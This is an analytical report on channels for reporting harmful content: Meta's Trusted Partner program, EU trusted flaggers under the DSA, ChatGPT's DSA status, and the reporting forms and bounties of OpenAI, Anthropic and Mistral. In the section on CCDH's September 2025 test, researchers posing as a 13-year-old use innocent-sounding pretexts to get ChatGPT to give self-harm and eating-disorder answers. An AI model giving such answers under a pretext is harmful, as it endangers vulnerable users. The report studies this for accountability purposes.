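Meta did not publish the kind of figures Internews had wanted until after a case from Haiti. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Haitian police station video* (2024), in May 2023 a Facebook user who claimed to run a media page posted a video of people entering a police station and approaching a cell. The cell held an alleged member of the 5 Seconds Gang, a prominent armed group. People tried to break into the cell. Someone shouted that they were going to break the lock, and there was a call for a lynching.

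Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* says that a partner reported the video 11 days after the user posted it. Meta then assessed the risk of real-world harm and removed the video eight days after the report. Even if Meta had acted on the report immediately, the video would have been up for 11 days, because neither Meta's automated tools nor its reviewers had caught it earlier.

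The case went to the Oversight Board, a separate body whose decisions on individual posts bind Meta. The Board agreed that the video broke the rule against incitement. But a majority found that after nearly three weeks the danger had fallen far enough for Meta to apply its newsworthiness allowance, an exception for posts the public has an interest in seeing. Meta had to restore the video. Its slow response had affected which decision was correct, because removing the video could have protected someone in the first few days but by the third week did little except hide a record of what had happened.

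In the same December 2023 decision, the Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responded to partners. Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video* lists the recommendation as one the company would implement in full. In February 2025, Meta published four worldwide metrics comparing the second quarter of 2022 with the second quarter of 2024.

| Measure | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
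| --- | --- | --- |
| Items that partners reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent on for policy review | over 40 | over 600 |

An item is a single post, video, account, page or group. A case is a partner's report, which may link to many items. Meta attributes the growth in reporting to the program's expansion, to conflicts such as those in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza, and to better training for partners. It attributes the faster replies to that training, simpler procedures and new tools.

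The last row covers items that reviewers could not settle under the existing rules, or that needed a judgement about imminent physical harm. Their share rose from about one in 300 items to one in 80. Meta takes this as a sign that partners have become better at finding new kinds of harm. Its reviewers may also have become more willing to ask for help, which would benefit partners whose expertise had gone unused.

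### How both accounts can be true

On 21 June 2022, Internews sent the report that took 232 days to answer. Meta gives a median response time of 1.02 days for that quarter. Both figures can be correct, because the median shows only that half of the cases took about a day or less, not how long the other half took. If Meta answered 99 cases in one day each and the hundredth in 232 days, the median would be one day and the mean 3.3 days.

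The five-day measure shows more of the slow cases. If Meta resolved 69 percent of cases within five days in that quarter, the other 31 percent took longer than the one to five days that Meta told Internews it generally expected. At about 1,000 escalations a month, counting each as one case, that is about 900 slow cases in three months, or about two per partner. One partner in the review estimated that most of its reports got an answer within five days but that about 20 percent took weeks or got none. In Meta's figures for 2024, 19 percent of cases were not resolved within five days.

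In Internews's findings, a partner that has waited more than a month once counts the same as one that always waits that long. Partners sent an average of one report every two weeks, or 26 a year. If each report had an independent one-in-ten chance of taking more than a month, a partner that sent 26 would have about a 94 percent chance of waiting that long at least once that year. Almost every partner could therefore truthfully describe a very long delay even if most reports got a quick answer.

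However, the delays were probably not spread randomly across partners. Internews found that a small number of partners sent a large share of the reports, and Meta calculates its median across cases rather than partners. Suppose five busy partners sent 70 of 100 cases and heard back within a day, while 30 other partners sent one case each and waited a month. The median would be one day and Meta would have resolved 70 percent of cases within five days, even though 30 of the 35 partners had waited a month. If the busy partners were in Ukraine, or knew people at Meta, this would look much like what the review found. Meta has not published the figures that would show whether this happened.

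Partners also don't always get what they asked for in cases that count as resolved. Meta measures turnaround up to its final response, which can be a standard message that the post breaks no rule. Several partners complained of such replies, some of which seemed unrelated to what they had reported. A quick refusal improves both the median and the five-day figure. Meta doesn't explain how it counts cases that never get a final response. These cases have no turnaround time, so they may be missing from the median. The figures can't include emails from unlisted addresses, since Meta never received them, and it is unclear whether Meta counts reports that arrive by Signal or WhatsApp.

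The review's weakness is its sample. Partners with a grievance had more reason to talk to Internews than satisfied ones, and the groups Internews knew may not have been typical. Both problems could make delays look more common than they were. Meta could have reduced them by telling all 465 partners about the review, which weakens its complaint about the sample. Sampling bias also does not cast doubt on individual delays with recorded start and end dates.

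Meta's figures are good evidence that a typical case got a fast answer and that the service improved between 2022 and 2024. The improvement was smaller for partners whose cases took the longest. The number of items quadrupled over those two years. If the average case contained as many items in 2024 as in 2022, about two and a half times as many cases took more than five days in 2024, even though their share of all cases fell.

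Which cases were slow matters more, because a week's delay is a nuisance when an account has been hacked but can lead to a death when a post calls for a lynching. Meta says that it puts imminent harm first. If it always did, the slowest cases would mostly be less urgent ones, but the Haitian video took eight days. Some dangerous cases are also likely to be slow because they are hard to judge. Internews printed Meta's explanation that partners often send borderline cases that several teams have to investigate. These are the coded threats and false accusations that Meta needs local knowledge to recognize, and they are likely to take longer than an obvious slur.

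Meta could settle most of this with data it presumably already has, since the channel gives each report a case number. It would need to publish how long it takes to answer 90 and 99 percent of cases, and what share never get an answer. It would also need to separate urgent reports from the rest and show how often it acted on each group. Testing the comparison between Ukraine and Ethiopia would require a breakdown by country, because the regional figures Meta published group each country with the rest of its continent. Internews also asked Meta to show each partner its own average and longest wait, which would let a small group check whether the worldwide median reflected its experience.

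### The program in 2025 and 2026

Meta wrote in its human rights report for 2024 that the program led it to remove more than 100,000 pieces of content that year. If partners reported content at the second-quarter rate all year, they reported nearly 200,000 items, about twice the number removed. Meta also says it "revamped" the channel between mid-2024 and mid-2025 and now responds to escalations faster, but the report gives no newer response times.

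In the following year's report, Meta (2026) reports more than 60,000 removals for 2025, a drop of about 40 percent. The report's pages on the program don't include response times or the number of partners. In August 2026, Meta's public description of the program, last updated in January 2023, still gave the total as over 400 partners in 113 countries. Those numbers were already out of date in February 2023, when the company gave Internews the higher figures.

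Partners still use the channel to warn Meta. Meta reports that partners in the Democratic Republic of Congo warned it in 2025 about escalating violence in the east of the country. It says these warnings led it to designate the conflict under its crisis protocol, which allows faster action against dangerous content. Meta had been monitoring the area since late 2021. When criminal groups in Colombia were threatening and attacking journalists, partners there reported profiles that represented those groups.

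Meta does not explain the drop in removals. Partners may have had less to report in 2025 because 2024 had an unusual number of elections. In January 2025 Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct to permit more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. A post that a partner could get removed in 2024 may have been allowed a year later, in which case the lower figure reflects the new rules and is weak evidence of how Meta treats its partners.

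Partners may also have had less money for monitoring. The Trump administration closed most of USAID's operations in early 2025, and USAID had helped fund the groups that reported most regularly. There are no public figures on how many partners lost a grant or cut back their monitoring. But Meta relies on reports it does not pay for, so it can lose its best sources in a country when other funders withdraw.

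Taking that money may now also be politically risky. *Trump takes victory lap after USAID files released* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the administration has put roughly 250 of the agency's files online, including emails and webinar recordings, and that the president accused the agency of wasting money on censorship. Samantha Power, a former head of USAID, called the files "cherry-picked" and said they did not support the administration's claims of fraud and abuse. Partners already had reason to keep their role quiet, because several work under governments or near armed groups whose posts they report, and they had told Internews that exposure could put them in danger.

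## Trusted flaggers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, national regulators appoint organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give priority to their reports. This channel depends less on a company's goodwill than Meta's does, since Meta chooses its own partners, keeps their names secret and decides how quickly to answer them. The flaggers' names and yearly results are public. But the channel covers only illegal content, and the EU adopted the law a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

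### From notice to decision

Anyone can send an ordinary notice. Article 16, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires every hosting service (one that stores material for its users) to offer an easy electronic way to report specific items that the sender considers illegal. The notice must explain why the material is illegal and where to find it, identify the sender and include a statement of good faith (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Article 22 Digital Services Act*). The service must then confirm receipt and later tell the sender what it decided. Meta did not always do this for its partners.

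The DSA relies on other laws to determine what content is illegal. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 3 defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law, or a member state's law that is compatible with EU law. The same post can therefore be illegal in one member state and legal in another.

A trusted flagger submits notices through the same mechanism as everyone else. Under Article 22, as reproduced by Prighter, online platforms must give priority to notices within the flagger's area of expertise and decide on them "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in hours or days. The platform still has to judge whether the material is illegal, and the flagger cannot order it to remove anything.

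It is unclear how to measure the priority platforms give to trusted flaggers' notices. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven flagger organisations in late 2025 and then held a workshop with some of them. Participants debated whether response time should be measured from when they send a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. If it is measured from the acknowledgement, a platform can improve its measured response time by acknowledging notices late.

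To become a flagger, an organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that oversees the DSA in its country. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists three criteria:

- expertise in detecting and reporting illegal content
- independence from online platforms
- diligent, accurate and objective work

Only organisations based in the EU can apply, so neither the Durban helpline nor the Ethiopian groups that warned Meta would qualify. Once awarded, the status is valid with platforms across the EU. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that its application took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work.

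Each year, flaggers must publish how many notices they sent, the kinds of illegal content they reported and what the platforms did in response. If a flagger sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices, a platform can inform the coordinator, who may investigate, suspend the flagger during the investigation and then revoke its status. Platforms can also stop processing notices from anyone who often sends manifestly unfounded ones. But as van de Kerkhof points out, platforms have little interest in disputing a flagger's notices, so a careless flagger could go unnoticed if platforms accept whatever it sends.

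### Ninety organisations in 22 countries

National coordinators had named 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the 27 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). There were 16 in January 2025. The 90 include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors that report scams in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal.

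The Commission's spring 2026 list had just over 70 trusted flaggers, with the most in Italy, followed by Austria and France. About a third of the organisations covered intellectual property, about as many covered the protection of minors, and many covered several subjects. Only a handful covered incitement to self-harm, including Telefono Azzurro, an Italian children's charity.

The number of trusted flaggers overstates how many local groups have gained a priority channel for warning of harm to people nearby, because it includes organisations such as copyright firms that find pirated films. Consumer organisations complain that they are barely represented among the flaggers. Euroconsumers (2026), which speaks for several of them, argues that groups that handle consumers' complaints can spot new scams early.

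Trusted flaggers also send only about 0.1 percent of all notices that very large online platforms receive, according to a European Commission estimate cited by Euroconsumers.

### What a 97 percent removal rate means

Point de Contact, a Paris association, became a trusted flagger in March 2025. According to Better Internet for Kids, an EU website, the association sent 29,640 notifications that year, and platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97 percent. For child protection content, the removal rate was 99.88 percent.

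Platforms hardly ever rejected Point de Contact's notices. They may have agreed with the notices because they were accurate, or they may have removed whatever the group sent without looking closely, and the removal rate would be the same in either case.

Earlier research reviewed by van de Kerkhof is mixed on whether platforms give some flaggers' reports more weight. Under a German law that the DSA has since replaced, platforms removed 18 percent of what specialist complaint bodies reported and 14 percent of what individuals reported, a gap too small to suggest that platforms deferred to the specialists. However, a 2017 study of copyright complaints found that platforms removed much more of what rights holders reported through privileged channels, often without much review. When the Dutch interior ministry flagged election disinformation to Facebook, the company did not comply, but this example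 covers only five requests.

The kind of content probably explains much of the difference. A hotline analyst can usually recognise child abuse material at once, while recognising hate speech may require knowledge of the speaker, the context and a particular country's law. One flagger that reports counterfeit goods and similar material told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had a very high success rate, but said its field was more clear-cut than political content.

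The removal rate for harder subjects can also be much lower than the overall rate. Better Internet for Kids does not give the number of child protection notices. If they made up half of Point de Contact's total, the removal rate for everything else would be about 94 percent. If they made up nine-tenths, it would be about 73 percent, which would be a much better guide than the overall rate for a group that reports threats or harassment.

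A removal rate also doesn't measure speed, which mattered most in the Haitian police station case. A platform that removed every post after a month would still have a rate of 100 percent. Removal rates don't show whether the material stayed down, either. One interviewee described large pages that platforms had taken down three times and were restoring again after the pages' owners appealed under the DSA. Finally, without a comparison of similar notices sent with and without trusted flagger status, a removal rate can't show what the status adds.

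Sekwenz and colleagues conclude from interviews with seven organisations that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often. Their evidence does not include the platforms' accounts or measured response times, but the interviewees had reported content both before and after getting the status.

The same people described serious obstacles. One organisation could report only 20 links at a time to Meta, whereas it used to send a single email. Another platform accepted at most ten links and gave the flagger a web page that expired after an hour. Some flaggers got repeated requests for information and then no further reply. One organisation had sent dozens of reports but found perhaps fewer than ten of them in the Commission's public database of moderation decisions. The interviewees suspected that platforms had attributed the removals to breaches of their own rules, which would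 leave the flaggers' work out of the figures.

In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines that address some of this. The *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), a response from two free-expression groups, supports a paragraph under which reporting should be no more restrictive for trusted flaggers than for ordinary users or a platform's voluntary partners. The limit of 20 links seems hard to reconcile with that.

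### Objections to the system

The same two groups worry that platforms will check priority notices less thoroughly and remove lawful speech. A user whose post is removed can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body, which was not possible under the old private arrangements, according to van de Kerkhof. But the platform does not have to tell the user that a trusted flagger reported the post, so the user can contest the removal without learning that the same organisation is behind many such mistakes.

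National laws make this worse. Van de Kerkhof gives the example of advertisements with LGBT content, which Hungarian law restricts. If a Hungarian flagger reported one, an inattentive platform might remove it in every member state. The platform could block it only in Hungary, but it would first have to notice that the legal problem was specific to Hungary. Hungary's law may also conflict with EU law, in which case the advertisement would not be illegal content.

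Critics also object to state bodies acting as flaggers. Brussels Signal's *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that flaggers must be independent of platforms but not of governments, so a ministry could get posts removed without the safeguards that apply to a formal order. The objection has some merit, because a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can regulate it. Police units can in principle become flaggers too, although none of the 90 is a law enforcement body.

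The Commission's draft partly addresses this objection. Under the draft, national authorities that can order platforms to remove content should not also be trusted flaggers, and coordinators should check that applicants are free from political influence. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* welcomes the first rule but finds it too narrow, since a police unit that cannot order removals may still be investigating the person whose post it reports.

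On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor social media for material linked to people smuggling and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex would also be able to ask national authorities to issue removal orders. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw these powers, arguing that platforms would treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders". The Commission maintains that the proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order. It does so formally, since Frontex could only request orders. But a platform that refused a notice from Frontex would know that an order might follow. The Commission's draft guidelines are meant to prevent this confusion between notices and orders, though they will not be binding.

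The most immediate problem for many flaggers is money. The DSA provides no funding, so staff do the work alongside their other duties. One interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that some organisations do not apply because they know they won't be paid. Another said the arrangement felt like a way for highly profitable platforms to pass their responsibilities to others. Internews made a similar complaint about Meta's program.

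Platforms could fund trusted flaggers, but applicants have to show that they are independent of platforms. One interviewee's organisation had to prove that it received little or no money from them. According to Euroconsumers, which welcomes this approach, the draft guidelines do not automatically treat such funding as incompatible with independence. A flagger that relied on a platform's grant might hesitate to complain about that platform's slow replies, so money from a public fund would be safer. Without outside money, the system favours trade associations and firms whose members or clients pay for the work, and groups that represent poorer or less organised communities may never apply.

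The remaining objection is that much harmful content is legal. One interviewee said that the Act covered far less than the organisation's daily work, which included "highly problematic" but lawful material. Van de Kerkhof sees the limit to illegal content as a safeguard, because it prevents a state body from using a platform's vague rules to remove speech that parliament never banned. This is a good reason to keep the limit for public authorities, but it is less persuasive for a helpline, which cannot punish anyone and mostly wants the platform to look at a dangerous post.

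Flaggers can still use voluntary programs for such material. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the Commission found 47 of these programs, including Meta's partner program, and that platforms run 31 of them. But flaggers who use these programs again depend on the company's goodwill. EFF and ARTICLE 19 also want the Commission to ensure that the DSA's system does not push aside groups without trusted flagger status, including those outside the EU.

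### Whether the system covers ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was the first generative AI service subject to the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI's own reports under the Act had treated the function as a search engine since 2024.

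Whether a helpline can use the DSA to report a dangerous answer depends on which services each article covers.

| Article | Duty | Services covered | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Accept and answer notices of illegal content | Hosting services, including online platforms | Disputed |
| 22 | Give priority to trusted flaggers | Online platforms | Not as a search engine; arguably for custom GPTs |
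| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, though perhaps not for the chat function |

The new designation does not make Article 22 apply. That article is in a section of the Act for providers of online platforms, which Article 3 defines separately from search engines. An online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't meet that definition, because only the user sees the answer.

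Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and sometimes open to other people, are a better candidate. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs give ChatGPT some features of an online platform, making the service a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. If a regulator or court agreed, Article 22 could apply to that part of ChatGPT without another designation, because the article is not limited to very large platforms. A trusted flagger could then demand priority for a report about a public custom GPT that spread illegal hate speech, but not for a report about an answer that one person received in private.

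The dispute over Article 16 is about whether a search engine is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse say that it is, because it stores users' queries to give them better results. They also point out that the Act repeatedly groups search engines with platforms, and that lawmakers dropped a plan to give search engines their own category. But the final text does not place search engines in any of its three service categories, and they accept that scholars have not reached a consensus.

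Article 16 is also difficult to apply to ChatGPT because the Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides. A helpline would be reporting a potentially harmful answer, which the model writes. The article fits a user's prompt or uploaded file more easily.

Even if Article 16 applies, the sender has to argue that the answer is illegal. Advice to treat severe headaches in late pregnancy with herbal tea could kill someone, but it may not break any law on content. A notice about an answer that encouraged suicide would have a better chance of succeeding in a country where encouraging suicide is a crime.

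Articles 34 and 35 cover more than illegal content. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI will have to assess at least once a year the risks its service poses, including those to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable measures against them. Article 35(1) lists measures it could take, including starting or adjusting cooperation with trusted flaggers (point (g)). OpenAI could offer helplines a priority channel as one way of reducing risk, but the article does not require it to. The Commission could still criticise OpenAI if its measures as a whole were too weak.

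These duties may not cover all of ChatGPT. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and its decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They write that the search function now has these duties, but it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Snapchat is a precedent for covering only part of a service, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries, so limiting the duties to search could leave out more than half of what people ask it.

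There are two arguments for including the rest of ChatGPT along with its search function. Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it answers from its training data alone, since it meets the same need for information. The first argument seems stronger because it doesn't require a broader definition of search. Users type all their questions into the same box and ChatGPT determines when to search, so OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of answers that use search without looking at those that don't.

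Under either reading, a helpline could not use trusted flagger status to make OpenAI review a private ChatGPT conversation sooner. If Telefono Azzurro found that ChatGPT had given a child dangerous advice in such a conversation, it would have to use the same channels as any other member of the public. An assessment of ChatGPT's risks to mental health may lead OpenAI to change the product, but it does not entitle anyone to a reply about a particular conversation.

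## AI developers' reporting channels and a test of OpenAI's

A helpline that finds a dangerous chatbot answer has to use the channels open to everyone: a button in the product, a web form, an email address or a bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding faults. OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and the French developer Mistral AI all let outsiders report harmful answers. OpenAI and Anthropic promise little in return. Campaigners who tested OpenAI's web form in 2025 got one reply to 20 reports.

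### What OpenAI accepts

To report an answer inside ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down icon under it, opens the list of issues and picks "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's instructions. Only someone who has the conversation open can do this, so the nurse in Durban could not have. If a caller created a shared link to the conversation, the nurse could open the link and report it. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says that this does not require an account.

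Without a link, she would have to use OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*. There, OpenAI accepts reports of illegal content and of anything that may break its usage policies. It asks for web addresses where they exist and, if the sender thinks the content is illegal, which law it breaks. The sender should then get confirmation that the report arrived.

OpenAI writes in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, that it aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell senders whether it took enforcement action, "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and describes no faster route for urgent reports.

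The same page lists the actions OpenAI may take: warning users, restricting their accounts, stopping them from sharing content, blocking search results, limiting access to custom GPTs and removing forum posts. It does not list retraining the model or changing its instructions. For a private answer that did not draw on a web search, the only listed actions that apply are those against the user, such as the pregnant woman with a headache in the nurse's case.

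The list seems to come from a process built for things users write. In its report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI said it first checks whether content provided by a user violates its terms and then, if someone has alleged a legal violation, whether the content breaks the law. The nurse's complaint, however, is about what the model wrote. On its page *The Australian Online Safety Act*, OpenAI promises to investigate reports of harmful content and to help prevent "violative URLs or responses" from reaching other users. It may well pass complaints like the nurse's to people who can change the model, but it doesn't explain how a report gets from the web form to them or who decides that an answer needs fixing.

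If a report leads to no action, Australians can complain to OpenAI that it is not meeting its legal duties, including those on content reporting. OpenAI says it will acknowledge the complaint and aims to review it within ten business days, though complex cases may take longer. This target is for complaints about OpenAI's compliance, so it does not automatically apply to a report of a dangerous answer. Australians can also complain to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator.

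OpenAI prefers to receive reports in English. It translates messages in other languages with internal tools and replies in English, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In the six months to September 2026, ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, most of whom presumably have a first language other than English. In mid-2026, the Malay version of OpenAI's page about reporting shared links showed a notice that the page was not yet available in that language, followed by the English text.

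Translation would at least let a reviewer read the nurse's screenshot, but it would not help if the reviewer then tested the question only in English. For other questions, OpenAI's official contact point for EU users is an AI chat tool on its help site. There is also a phone number with a North American toll-free prefix.

### Anthropic and Mistral

Any user or member of the public can report a problematic answer from Claude, according to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. One form is for content that the sender thinks should be removed or restricted because it breaks Anthropic's usage policy or local law. Anthropic also has an inbox for safety problems, and in a 2025 version of its documentation it invited people to report "any erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses" there, which would include bad medical advice in Zulu. Anthropic's page doesn't ask for reports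 in a particular language or promise a reply.

Anthropic asks people who report safety issues to give enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. This is reasonable, and easy for a researcher who has run a prompt many times, but a nurse reporting a dangerous answer may have only a screenshot. If the model gives that answer one time in ten, she could copy the question exactly and Anthropic's staff could still see nothing wrong in their first few tries. Asking how many times she tried the question, or promising to run it a set number of times, would address this better than asking for detail.

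Mistral's form has an even wider scope. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* invites reports of anything that breaks its usage policy, that is otherwise illegal or "that you consider harmful". However, the sender gives Mistral a worldwide right to access the reported content, including what the user typed, to improve its services. The right lasts as long as the intellectual property rights in the content. A helpline would need to ask whether its caller had agreed to this before it sent Mistral her questions about her pregnancy.

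### Bounties

Developers make firmer promises in their bounty programs, but mostly for other kinds of fault. Anthropic's security bounty, run through the company HackerOne, covers weaknesses in its code and infrastructure. In the May 2026 rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, to tell the sender if it confirms the weakness and to try to keep the sender informed. The rules exclude harmful content, invented facts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic directs people who find these to an email address, which the three-day promise does not cover.

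OpenAI's safety bounty comes closer to what a helpline would need. OpenAI launched it in March for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the listed risks concern AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's own information, or ways around account bans. An attack that hijacks an agent through hidden text has to work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are ways around content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety.

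OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if the flaws lead directly to user harm and specific steps would fix them. The nurse's report might meet the first condition but could hardly meet the second, since she doesn't know whether the fault lies in the model, a filter or the instructions.

| Channel | Who can use it | Are harmful answers in scope? | Promised reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
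| OpenAI's button in ChatGPT | The user with the conversation | Yes | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's web form | Anyone | Yes, if they may break OpenAI's policies or the law | A receipt, and news of enforcement "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Case by case | No time given |
| Anthropic's form and safety inbox | Users and the public | Yes | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Security researchers | No | Acknowledgement within three business days |

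Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports only, so a security researcher who finds a hole in its servers knows when to expect a reply, but a health worker who finds that Claude gives dangerous advice does not. Security teams have had a long time to settle how they deal with outsiders. Security reports are also usually easier to judge than reports of harmful answers, because an attack either works or doesn't. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic promises to acknowledge only one kind, since acknowledging a report requires no judgement.

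### No priority channel for civil society

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly offers a priority channel for civil society like Meta's Trusted Partner program. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the ways third parties can report vulnerabilities and safety issues: a form for security flaws, its bounty programs, the safety inbox and informal contact with researchers. None is reserved for helplines or rights groups. OpenAI has a portal reserved for public authorities, and registering requires a government credential.

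Both companies could have private reporting arrangements. Anthropic writes that it works with civil society on subjects such as child safety and elections, and that outside experts help test its models against its usage policy. Participants in that work probably know an employee to write to, as the groups in Myanmar did. Meta at least describes its program publicly, so groups outside it can learn that it exists.

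Evidence from social media suggests that a separate channel for expert organisations can make a large difference. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, summarises a study by digiQ, a group that monitors online hate speech. Platforms removed over 85 percent of the illegal content that digiQ reported through such channels. When digiQ used the ordinary procedure, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report. TikTok took half an hour, but left nearly 80 percent of the content up.

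### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online harms and campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, tested OpenAI's web form in September 2025. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, its researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used a VPN to make the account appear to be in Ireland. The only setting they changed was to stop OpenAI from using the conversations to train its models.

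On 16 September they held two conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot hesitated, they sometimes gave an innocent-sounding reason for the question. They counted an answer as harmful if it could help a user hurt herself or made such behaviour seem normal or attractive.

The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers, one at a time. Each time, they chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason and then the matching subcategory. They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks and saw one reply, which came on 24 September, seven days after the reports. In it, OpenAI did not say which report it was answering, address the harmful answers or give the girl any next step.

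A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the reply rate. One reply in 20 is 5 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. If OpenAI's true reply rate were 25 percent, a test like this would produce one reply or none about one time in 40. Even at that rate, three-quarters of senders would hear nothing within two weeks.

The interval assumes that OpenAI handled each report independently, which it probably did not. All 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations. A reviewer may have grouped them and answered once, which would explain why the reply did not refer to a particular report. A spam filter might also have caught so many similar messages from one sender. In either case, the test would be closer to one observation than to 20, and would be weak evidence of how often OpenAI answers people who send one report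 each.

Two weeks was also a short wait compared with Facebook's 41 days, so some of the missing replies may have arrived in October. That excuse is weaker for a report about suicide than for one about an insult, and it doesn't cover a failure to send receipts, which take almost no effort. By June 2026, OpenAI was telling senders on its form to expect a receipt. CCDH doesn't mention any automatic receipts. If it counted them as replies, 19 reports did not get even a receipt. If it didn't count them, OpenAI did somewhat better than the headline suggests.

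OpenAI could argue that these were the wrong reports for the form, because its EU page describes the form as a way to report illegal content under the DSA, and an answer about extreme dieting is probably legal in Ireland. But OpenAI also takes reports of policy violations through the form, and it had created categories there for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A 13-year-old who picked one of those could reasonably think the form was meant for reports like hers.

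She could still have given OpenAI too little to work with. A private answer has no web address unless the user creates a shared link, and CCDH doesn't explain how it identified the 20 answers. If it pasted the text without a link, reviewers may have had trouble finding the conversation. They may also have disagreed with CCDH and judged some answers acceptable, since ChatGPT had surrounded several of them with warnings and offers of safer help. The first possibility would justify a reply asking for a link, and the second would justify one explaining the decision.

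The result is therefore good evidence that a child's reports about suicide could go unanswered for two weeks in September 2025. It doesn't give a reliable response rate or show how OpenAI would have treated a message from a named helpline or one sent with the thumbs-down button. CCDH also didn't check whether OpenAI changed anything, which can't be inferred from whether it replied.

CCDH had a political interest in the result. It wanted the European Commission to bring ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, and the Commission was considering this in late October, when Brandstätter (2025) reported on the study in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. That interest is a reason to look for design choices that favored the result CCDH wanted. CCDH reported only the 20 worst answers, for example, but this should have made a reply more likely, because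 those answers most warranted OpenAI's attention.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the test. At a briefing in May 2026, CCDH took a question about how companies had reacted to its findings in general. It answered that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were constantly improving their safety features, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026).

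At the briefing, CCDH also presented its tests of the models' answers. In response to one set of questions, GPT-5 produced harmful content 53 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an earlier model. This supports CCDH's view that there was something to report, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did with the 20 reports. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of the reporting form since, though doing so would be inexpensive. Ten organisations in different countries could each send one real report in their own language and record the date of every receipt, reply and change in the chatbot's answer.

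### What the transparency reports count

Companies' own records could answer questions that a test with 20 reports cannot. The DSA requires companies to report yearly figures on the notices they receive, and OpenAI's report for 2025 covers the month of CCDH's test. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the report's spreadsheets. The services covered include ChatGPT's ordinary chat function, search, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI also counts notices from trusted flaggers.

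OpenAI sorts notices by the category the sender chose. If reviewers find a different kind of violation, they act on it, but the notice stays in the sender's category. If a helpline chose "other" because no other category fitted, OpenAI would therefore count its notice under "other", even if the company agreed that the reported answer endangered pregnant women. If reviewers find no violation, they close the report without further action.

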